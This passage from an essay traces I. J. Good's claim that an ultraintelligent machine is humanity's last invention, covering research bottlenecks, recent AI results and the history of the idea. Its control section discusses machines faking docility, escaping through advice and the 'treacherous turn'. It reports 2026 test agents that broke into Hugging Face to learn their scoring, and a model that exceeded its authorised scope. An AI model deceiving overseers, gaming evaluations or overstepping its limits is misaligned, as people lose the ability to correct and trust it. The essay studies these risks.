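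People can also keep their jobs when machines are better at everything, if machine time is scarce. It can then be more efficient to use machines where their lead over people is greatest and give people the work where that lead is smallest. Economists call this comparative advantage. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects it to protect human work for a while, especially in the physical world. He thinks that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will become much more productive at the remaining 10 per cent, which will expand to employ almost everyone. In the long run, he expects AI to become so broadly effective and so cheap that comparative advantage no longer protects human work.

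Human invention would lose its market value only if machines were cheap and plentiful as well as better at inventing than people. They would also have to do practical work such as building and testing prototypes. Even then, some people would go on inventing for pleasure. Amodei says he can spend a day trying to get better at a video game without caring that someone else plays it much better.

### Whether problems would run out

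In 1965 Good wrote that machines would create social problems, but only that they "might" be able to solve them. His 1962 essay named two of these problems. Machines would contribute to overpopulation by helping to eliminate disease, and to unemployment by designing efficient robots. A machine that creates new problems while solving others may never solve them all.

The editor who added a note to that essay argued that some problems might take even a very good machine a long time to solve, and that people might keep an advantage in some fields because they can draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. A problem can also take a long time for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

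Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells grow and animals age at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists cannot choose between theories without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts. The laws of physics also constrain any machine.

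Amodei uses a concept from economics to combine these limits. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots do little good once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from a little more intelligence when everything else stays the same. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, as Good predicted, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will become the limit.

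### When thinking is half of the work

Suppose a project takes ten years, five spent thinking and five spent waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits. If a machine makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes five years, so it is only twice as fast.

More generally, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and a machine does it *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

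1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a computer.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed of the project if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed if thinking is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
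| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If thinking is half of the work in a project, a machine that thinks ten times as fast as a person already delivers nearly all the possible gain, and an intelligence explosion beyond that point would add little. Most of the gain is still to come at that speed if thinking is 99 per cent of the work.

The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but a research laboratory can move money to whatever is holding it up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that does this with a fixed budget. In the model, people do some of the tasks and machines, including microscopes and computers, do the rest.

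In one of his examples, the laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, and progress becomes 2.25 times as fast when those machines become infinitely productive. The money saved on machines pays for 50% more people, and the machines' tasks no longer cause delays. Each of these effects speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because it cannot replace a telescope or a building, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

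In Jones's model, AI speeds up progress far more by taking over more tasks than by doing the same tasks better. An infinitely capable AI that takes over a quarter of the tasks people now do can speed up progress at most fourfold. If it takes over nine tenths, the limit is 225-fold.

These results depend on how much one slow task holds back the others. Jones bases his value for this effect on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared teams of people, not laboratories using AI. As an informal check, he notes that his computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, has not sped up nearly as much.

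François Chollet has suggested a more radical limit, which the economics writer Noah Smith discusses on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet conjectures that intelligence itself has an upper bound, so increasing it is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. If he is right, even a project that consisted entirely of thinking would eventually gain little from a more intelligent machine, though it could still gain from a faster one or from a million copies.

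### A drug trial

Drug development shows how small the gain from speeding up one step can be. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks* (Buntz, 2025) reported Anthropic's claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time for writing up clinical studies from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, which would make that step about ten thousand times as fast. But a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, and ten weeks is about 2 per cent of ten years, so saving ten weeks once per drug would barely change the launch date. The company would save more time if it had many such documents to write one after another, and Buntz writes that documentation and data processing commonly take up years of the total.

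Most of the rest is waiting, because researchers have to give the drug to patients and see what happens, and tumours don't grow or shrink faster when the researchers are cleverer.

Amodei accepts this but thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and measuring such a small effect takes a huge study. Better drugs would need smaller studies. As a rule of thumb, doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months.

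This is the best answer to the bottleneck argument, because the machine reduces the waiting instead of only thinking faster between waits. But a smaller trial still has to last long enough for the effect to appear. Amodei expects AI to double the human lifespan, but concedes that if it did so within ten years, people might not know by then that it had worked.

He forecasts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year drives most of this progress, and that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

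The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because a discovery that seems obvious afterwards may have been one of a thousand equally promising leads, the rest of which led nowhere. A more intelligent biologist might still have had to test many of them.

In Jones's model, with his usual assumptions, the forecast of a tenfold acceleration can come true only if AI, however brilliant, takes over about half of the research tasks that people now do. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that runs experiments through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. The forecast could be right if robots do the experiments, but if people do most of them on the AI's instructions, their manual work will limit the pace of research.

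### A proof that a computer can check

Finding a mathematical proof takes little besides thought, and Jones names pure mathematics as a field in which superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. If someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language made for machine-checked proofs, a computer can quickly check every step.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists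 claimed results on several famous problems, including one in operator algebras open since the 1940s.

If the results hold up, they are strong evidence that a machine can outdo specialists in a field of research. But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that by the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean. People have to read the arguments for the others, and reviewing a major result usually takes months or even years.

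Suppose a proof takes three hours to find and three months to review. A machine that found proofs a thousand times as fast would bring the accepted result forward by less than three hours. Writing every proof in Lean, so that a computer could check it, would remove most of the review time. But someone would still have to confirm that the statement it checked was the one mathematicians care about, and that the result was new.

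How much the remaining delay matters depends on what the result is for. An engineer who needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the computer. Mathematicians usually also want to understand why it is true, and how fast they can read limits how soon they do. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted called the release the start of a process, because people need time to understand the work and fit it into what they already know.

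It is also uncertain how much help the model had. OpenAI has said that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat any such claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results.

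The release offers little support for the idea that machines will soon solve everything, even in mathematics. There were more than ten times as many problems as families of published results. The two numbers don't correspond exactly, and OpenAI left out results it thought too minor, but the model evidently failed on many problems. People also still have things to add. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that a disproof the company's AI produced in May 2026 has already inspired further work.

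### Disputed credit for an enzyme

A biology case that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 is harder to judge. The company said Claude had found an unknown molecular system in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual form of the enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

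Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared key parts with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

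No public evidence shows that Mestre's work reached the model. If it did not, Claude took a day to independently repeat an observation that specialists had made more than a year earlier. That would be impressive, and it would give a laboratory less reason to pay someone to do such a search by hand. But it would show a machine catching up with the best people at one task, not surpassing them. The case would show even less if the work did reach the model.

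The 21 hours also cover only the search. Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Finding out will take more experiments, and their speed is limited by the living cells they depend on.

### From invention to use

An invention solves no problems until people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, built their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* around this point. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

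In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and spreading the products through society. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. One company can train a better language model, and another can build a legal research tool on it, but law firms then have to be persuaded to use the tool throughout their work. Each step has its own delays, and a more capable model does little to shorten those in the last.

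This is a good objection to the idea that machines will soon solve every problem, but a much weaker one to Good's sentence, since a machine could make all the inventions while people took decades to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor are also discussing less powerful machines than Good was. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and say that their account of how people and AI will divide the work doesn't apply to superintelligence. In that account, controlling AI systems will make up more and more of people's jobs, so people would still have paid work even if machines did much of the inventing.

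Using a technology also creates new problems. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Nobody can prepare solutions in advance for problems that nobody can foresee.

Delays can arise even in software, which can be made and distributed without factories or patients. If a company's programmers use AI to write code three times as fast, but the company releases new software only 1.25 times as often, Amdahl's law implies that writing code originally took 30 per cent of the time needed for each release. Even if coding became instantaneous, releases would be only about 1.4 times as frequent as they were before AI.

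Jones lists software design, along with pure mathematics, as a field in which thinking is nearly all of the work. The example of the imaginary company is consistent with this, since deciding what to build and finding out why it fails are also thinking, and better machines may learn to do both. Users' time is a different kind of limit. A machine that did all the work of making software could release far more of it, but people would have no more time to try it.

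## The condition that the machine stay under control

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Whether people could stop inventing therefore depends on the machine's behaviour as well as its ability. Writers often leave out this condition when they quote Good, so many people know the sentence without it.

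### Quotations that leave it out

An online page of quotations from Good puts a full stop after "need ever make", with no sign that the sentence continues, so readers don't see his condition that the machine stay under control. The page does include his claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Barrat at least marks his cut with an ellipsis, and he later restores the ending. A Roanoke College course page quotes the shortened version from his book but also includes his comment that the machine "will have to tell us itself". Bostrom keeps the ending in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the e-book service Bookmate reproduces the passage.

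Good himself left out the condition when he stated the claim in the conclusions of his 1965 paper, so a writer could quote that version without misquoting him.

The argument needs the condition because a method of controlling the machine would itself be an invention. Unless the machine supplied that method, people would still have at least one urgent invention to make.

An uncontrolled machine could also be the last invention if it left nobody alive to make another. The title of Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention*, allows for that meaning, but Good's sentence does not, because it is about the last invention people would need to make.

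### Asking the machine

Good's condition is less circular than it looks. People need a docile machine to find out how to keep it docile, but the machine doesn't have to be fully under control at the start. It only has to answer honestly when people ask how to control it, and they can then use the answer to strengthen their control. They would still have to act on the answer, since a prisoner might truthfully describe a prison's weak points and then escape through one that the guards hadn't fixed.

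It is much harder to know whether the answer is honest. By Good's measure, the weight of evidence, a reassuring answer would prove little. Suppose a docile machine would give sensible-looking advice 99 per cent of the time. A machine only pretending to be docile might do so 95 per cent of the time, since it benefits from the pretence. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.04, which gives a weight of evidence of 0.18 decibans. Good's colleagues at Bletchley Park took his advice to round to the nearest half deciban, so they would have scored this answer as zero.

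The result is very different if people can check the advice. If bad advice survived their checks only one time in a hundred, the ratio would be 99, or about 20 decibans, enough to turn even odds into 99 to 1. The condition is therefore easier to meet if the machine offers something engineers can test without trusting the machine, such as a proof that a computer can verify. Even then, someone has to decide whether the proved property is what people mean by control. And a machine that far surpasses its examiners may be able to predict which mistakes they will miss.

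Good's condition also mentions only the first machine, although he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. In the earlier example, where each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If each new machine has a 99 per cent chance of being as docile as its designer, and the chances are independent, the chance that docility lasts through all 49 steps is only about 61 per cent. A 99.9 per cent chance at each step raises this to 95 per cent. Docile machines might become better at building docile successors, but people would have to rely on the machines for that too, because people would understand each new design less well than the one before.

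### The aim of serving people

In the 1959 IBM paper, Good had proposed giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is a different safeguard from docility.

A docile machine accepts control even if it would otherwise act differently. A machine that tries to do what people want might need little control, but it might also resist being switched off if it could serve people better by staying on.

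Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, published twelve years before Good's lecture appeared in print, shows how such an aim could go wrong. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the forum Less Wrong (lukeprog, 2012), describes how the story's machines follow a rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" but end up interfering with every part of human life and lobotomising people who resist.

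The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, thought real machines could fail in a similar way. Good knew Wiener and reported a remark of his in the IBM paper. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963, retells W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200. Soon a man comes from the factory where their son works to tell them that machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering them £200.

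Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal-minded. He warned that if generals train a machine on a war game and tell it to win, it may win in a way that destroys their own side, unless their definition of victory includes survival. People usually avoid such mistakes by noticing that things are going wrong and turning back, but they can't do this if they can't inspect the machine's work until it has finished.

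Wiener didn't think failsafe devices were enough either, because they offer little protection against a danger that nobody has recognised. An engineer can design a pump to empty rather than explode when it breaks, but only because the engineer already knows that it might explode.

Wiener concluded that automation would demand more thought from people. A goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek human goals, so its designers have to work out in advance what they want, including things they would normally decide as they went along. He wrote that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock". Good's paper had yet to appear, but Wiener was rejecting much the same hope. Even if machines did all the inventing, people would still have the difficult job of deciding what the inventions were for.

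Today's language models are less literal than Wiener expected. They can often work out what someone meant by a badly worded request. This makes accidents like the one with the monkey's paw less likely, but a machine can understand a wish without aiming to grant it.

Good later suggested leaving even the question of aims to the machine. In a 1982 paper that lukeprog quotes, he observed that philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, and wondered whether people had to solve them before designing an ethical machine. He did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it.

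Asking a machine to solve ethics depends on the same docility condition as asking it how to keep it under control, but the answer is harder to check. Engineers can test a control device, at least in part. People can examine the reasons given for a solution to ethics, but they have no agreed test for whether it is right.

### Switching it off

Wiener (1960) argues in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that the danger comes from intelligence itself. He compares machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In ancient Rome, he writes, a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent master.

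The comparison is imperfect because slaves had interests of their own before anyone enslaved them, whereas a machine gets at least its first aims from the people who build and train it. Intelligence alone doesn't give it a reason to rebel. But Wiener's example shows that a master who understands less than his slave may be unable to tell whether the slave is obeying or steering him.

Wiener also warned that a machine may work so fast that people do not understand what it is doing until long after it has finished. He compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because the nerves do not signal the body's position. People with a working off switch could fail in the same way because they would not know when to use it.

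Ten years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. In passages that lukeprog quotes, he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also argued, against those who thought it would be enough to stand ready to cut the power, that the machine might take the switch away.

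Good wrote that the machine could recommend the appointment of its operators. It could suggest paying them well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation as carefully as that of politicians.

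In this story, the machine at first only gives advice, which people choose to follow. Good had relied on the machine's advice to keep it under control in 1965, but five years later he described how a machine could use advice to escape.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993 about locking the machine up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge wrote that over some years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that speed, five years of the prisoner's thinking would take less than three minutes of the masters' time.

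Both arguments assume, without proving, that the machine wants to escape. They show that if it did, a switch or a locked room would not be reliable protection. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) similarly argues that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so it is crucial that its designers give it friendly motivations at the start.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the difficulty of keeping such a machine under control the "control problem", and divides the possible solutions into limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals. He also warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to overcome human resistance. Good behaviour during testing, like sensible-looking advice, would then be poor evidence of docility, because a machine that was not docile could produce either.

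Bostrom differs from Good mainly on timing. He wants people to solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, because they may not get a second chance. Under Good's 1965 condition, people could build the machine first and then ask it how to keep it under control. If Bostrom is right, people would have to invent a way to control the first ultraintelligent machine before it could be the last invention they need to make.

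### One oracle or several

In his 1962 essay, Good wanted only one machine in the end, an oracle controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that multiple machines would come into conflict. People might trust the machine's advice more, though, if they could get a second opinion from another machine.

Good suggested that American and Russian machines might meet at a summit conference and join together. This doesn't fit well with control by the United Nations, because the machines themselves would be making the most important political decision of the century. Good seems to have been partly joking, since he ended the paragraph with "Oracles of the world unite!"

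A single oracle might prevent a war between machines, but people would have nothing to check its answers against. Several machines could each advise people on how to control the others, and an error or a lie by one might show up as a disagreement. This would work only if the machines didn't coordinate their answers, and Good expected them to communicate so closely that whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Agreement among them would then be little evidence that an answer was correct.

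Good also considered the objection that machines can't have proper motives because they don't feel pleasure or pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. The missile is a good answer because people only need to know what a machine will do, but it also shows that a machine can pursue its target effectively without caring about anyone.

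### From survival to extinction

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. Hurrying makes the docility condition harder to meet, because builders have less time to make sure the machine is docile. Good wrote nothing about how to balance speed against docility.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec supplied the missing argument for the opening claim. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Moravec accepts that intelligent machines threaten human existence but argues that people have little choice but to build them. He reasons that a deadly virus or a large asteroid will arrive sooner or later, and that a bigger and more capable culture has a better chance of dealing with it. This is a reason to build the machines eventually, but a much weaker reason to build them early, because large asteroids are rare and a few extra decades of work on control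 would add little to the risk of being hit by one.

Good eventually doubted his opening sentence, and Barrat gives the fullest account of this change. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His former assistant Leslie Pendleton kept a copy and gave it to Barrat after Good's death.

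In the biography, Good quotes the sentence about survival, says he wrote it during the Cold War, and adds that he now suspects "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings.

Barrat calls this a U-turn. Good's mood had certainly changed, but he had already mentioned extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965. In 1970 he even described a world in which people had died out and unconscious machines carried on. He gave that world a value of zero, which he thought better than a society where most people are miserable. By 1998 he thought the bad outcome was the likely one, although he wrote only that he "suspects" it, in a few playful lines he never published.

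Good's reason for changing the word is that countries competing with each other will not be able to stop the machines, not that nobody can build a docile one. A writer named Cade had explained in 1966 how that could happen, in a passage that lukeprog also quotes. A government that limits the information its machine has will get worse advice from it, while one that sets no limits will in effect hand over the country to the machine. Cade expected some government to do this, since a country run by such a machine would quickly come to dominate the others. On this view, people could lose control even if each machine did exactly what its government asked.

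### Control in 2026

Nobody has had to control an ultraintelligent machine yet, but in 2026 AI companies had trouble controlling much weaker ones. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored. This resembles Wiener's example of a machine that pursues only victory. His warning about timing also applied, since the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

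OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced another pause in late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

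A model that exceeds its authority is not docile, even by a modest standard, but OpenAI could still shelve it without the model's advice. Good's condition concerns a machine that people can no longer restrain without its help. The events of 2026 show that developers have not yet made much simpler systems reliably obedient, which gives little reason to trust the advice of a more capable one.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for AI companies to host outside evaluators, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators. His call resembles Good's hope in 1959 for a longer transition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about the pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down,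 and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

Axios reported in September that President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it can't be enforced in court.

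International competition, the obstacle that Good named in 1998, has received less attention. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November.

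## How the idea reached the founders of AI companies

Good's argument reached the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI mainly through other writers. Several of these founders have named the books and people that drew them to AGI or alarmed them about it, and nearly all of these influences date from the 1990s or later. Some links are well documented because the people involved wrote down what they had read or whom they had met. In other cases two writers merely had similar ideas, which is weak evidence of influence because Good himself had many forerunners.

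### A consultant on *2001*

Good's ideas first came near a mass audience through film. On 22 September 1965, early in the production of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the director Stanley Kubrick wrote to his colleague Roger Caras that he badly needed a "mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reproduces the memo, in which Kubrick asks whether IBM could lend him someone from England. Good lived in England and had done some work for IBM, but Kubrick doesn't name him, and IBM may have had nothing to do with his joining the film.

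Good certainly worked on the film. Virginia Tech describes him as a consultant, and Banks published a photograph of him at the studios in Borehamwood with Fred Ordway, one of the film's technical advisers. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, suggests that his writing on ultraintelligent machines must have made him the obvious choice. That is a reasonable guess about why Kubrick chose him, but it doesn't tell us what advice Good gave.

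The film's computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew of a spaceship. HAL falls far short of Good's condition that the machine be docile, but it never designs a better computer, so audiences saw the danger without the intelligence explosion. Kubrick had settled on the theme of a dangerous computer by August 1966, when he asked Caras whether IBM knew that the story was largely about "a psychotic computer".

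According to the Chessprogramming wiki, both the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Arthur C. Clarke's accompanying novel refer to Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. In the novel, Clarke imagines that the two men showed in the 1980s how neural networks could be grown automatically to suit any learning program. Clarke kept Good's ideas about neural networks, which most later writers left out.

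The film also influenced Anders Sandberg, who later worked on the dangers of AI. He told Sloan Science and Film's *The Spark* that he saw it on television as a teenager in Sweden and was "hooked". He went on to study existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, did more than anyone else to bring the idea of an intelligence explosion to a new audience. His website's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He made the full case ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre.

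In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He noted that von Neumann had already used the word, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea.

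Vinge quotes Good's paragraph, including the condition that the machine be docile. After an ellipsis, he adds the sentence from Good's conclusions that repeats the claim without that condition. He then complains that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but did not pursue "its most disturbing consequences". This is a little unfair, because Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and human redundancy in 1965, but he wrote only a few words about each, while Vinge made them his main subject.

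Vinge disagreed with Good mainly about whether the machine would be docile. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The comparison ignores that rabbits did not design people, but it changed the emphasis of the argument. In Good's version, people build the machine because they need it and hope it will help them stay in control, whereas in Vinge's version they lose control almost by definition.

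Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent this. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first. Good gave much the same reason for pessimism in the biography he wrote in 1998. He may have got it from Vinge, or he may have thought of it himself, since rivalry between nations was an obvious worry for anyone who had lived through the Cold War.

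Vinge took one hopeful idea from Good, a "Meta-Golden Rule" that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He suggested that if people could live by such a rule, that might be evidence about whether a superior machine would. He admitted that it was hard to see what a superior being would gain by following it. He could not find where Good had proposed the rule, and in his references he asked for help finding the source.

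Vinge saw several routes to the singularity besides building an intelligent machine, including computer networks that "wake up", biological improvements to the human brain, and people working so closely with computers that the combination becomes superhuman. He expected the last to be much easier than pure AI, since it starts from a mind that already works. He still listed several routes in his notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where Good's paper came first under the possibility that AI research succeeds.

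### Moravec and Kurzweil

Vinge borrowed one of his main technical premises from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had estimated when computers would match the brain's raw processing power. Vinge reported that most participants in a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that this was ten to forty years away. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than generally believed, and that the hardware might be ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never come.

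Vinge and Moravec may have influenced each other. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly different version of the essay, is among the files for one of Moravec's books. The connection between Moravec and Good is weaker. Moravec's 1988 argument that people need intelligent machines to survive resembles the opening sentence of Good's paper, but this does not show that Moravec had read it.

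The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to many more readers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he credits both Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and a website that collects his writings carries Vinge's essay as *What is the Singularity?* Kurzweil's own argument relied mainly on the exponential growth of computing power, and he was much more optimistic than Vinge. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) did not discuss the risks of AI. In his next book on the subject, Kurzweil answers "Yeah, basically" when an imaginary reader asks whether people are risking the survival of the human race for the benefits of AI.

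That next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, influenced Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that in about 2001, after reading the book, he had formed his views on when AGI would arrive. Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially for decades, and Legg concluded that researchers would eventually find learning methods that could use them.

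### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

In the 1990s, much of the discussion took place on an email list run by the Extropians, a mostly Californian group who hoped technology would overcome human limits, including death. Bostrom joined in 1995. Robin Hanson and the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky were also members.

By his own account, Yudkowsky got the idea from Vinge. He was reading a book of Vinge's stories when he came to a passage about extrapolating technology until prediction breaks down. He wrote that his reaction was "a vast feeling of 'Yep. He's right.'" and that he knew at once he would spend his life on the subject. In 1996, aged 17, he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He later adopted Good's term "intelligence explosion" and wrote a technical report about it.

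In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's paper. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the argument continued on the Extropian list. Yudkowsky thought another commentator had underestimated how different AI would be from people, and he began a long essay on how to build AI. In July 2000 he set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named after Vinge's term, with support from Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel.

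Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director in 2011, had never heard of the singularity when he read Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine. He thought the paragraph was probably correct and that it changed everything.

The institute was small, and most scientists who had heard of its subject did not take it seriously. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI's dangers, quotes the British astronomer Martin Rees, who placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

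Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was more receptive. He gave the institute $100,000 in February 2006, and later that year it held the first Singularity Summit, which became an annual conference. The Summits brought Yudkowsky's circle together with academics and wealthy people in the technology industry. DeepMind's founders later used one to find an investor.

### Legg's measure of superintelligence

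Legg, a New Zealander, had worked at WebMind, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. According to the *Shane Legg* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, he then took a doctorate in Switzerland, working with Marcus Hutter on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. He called his 2008 thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. According to an older encyclopedia entry, also titled *Shane Legg*, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, so he was connected with this movement before he had a company.

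Good had defined his machine by comparing it with people. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any agent, human or not, and they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π)

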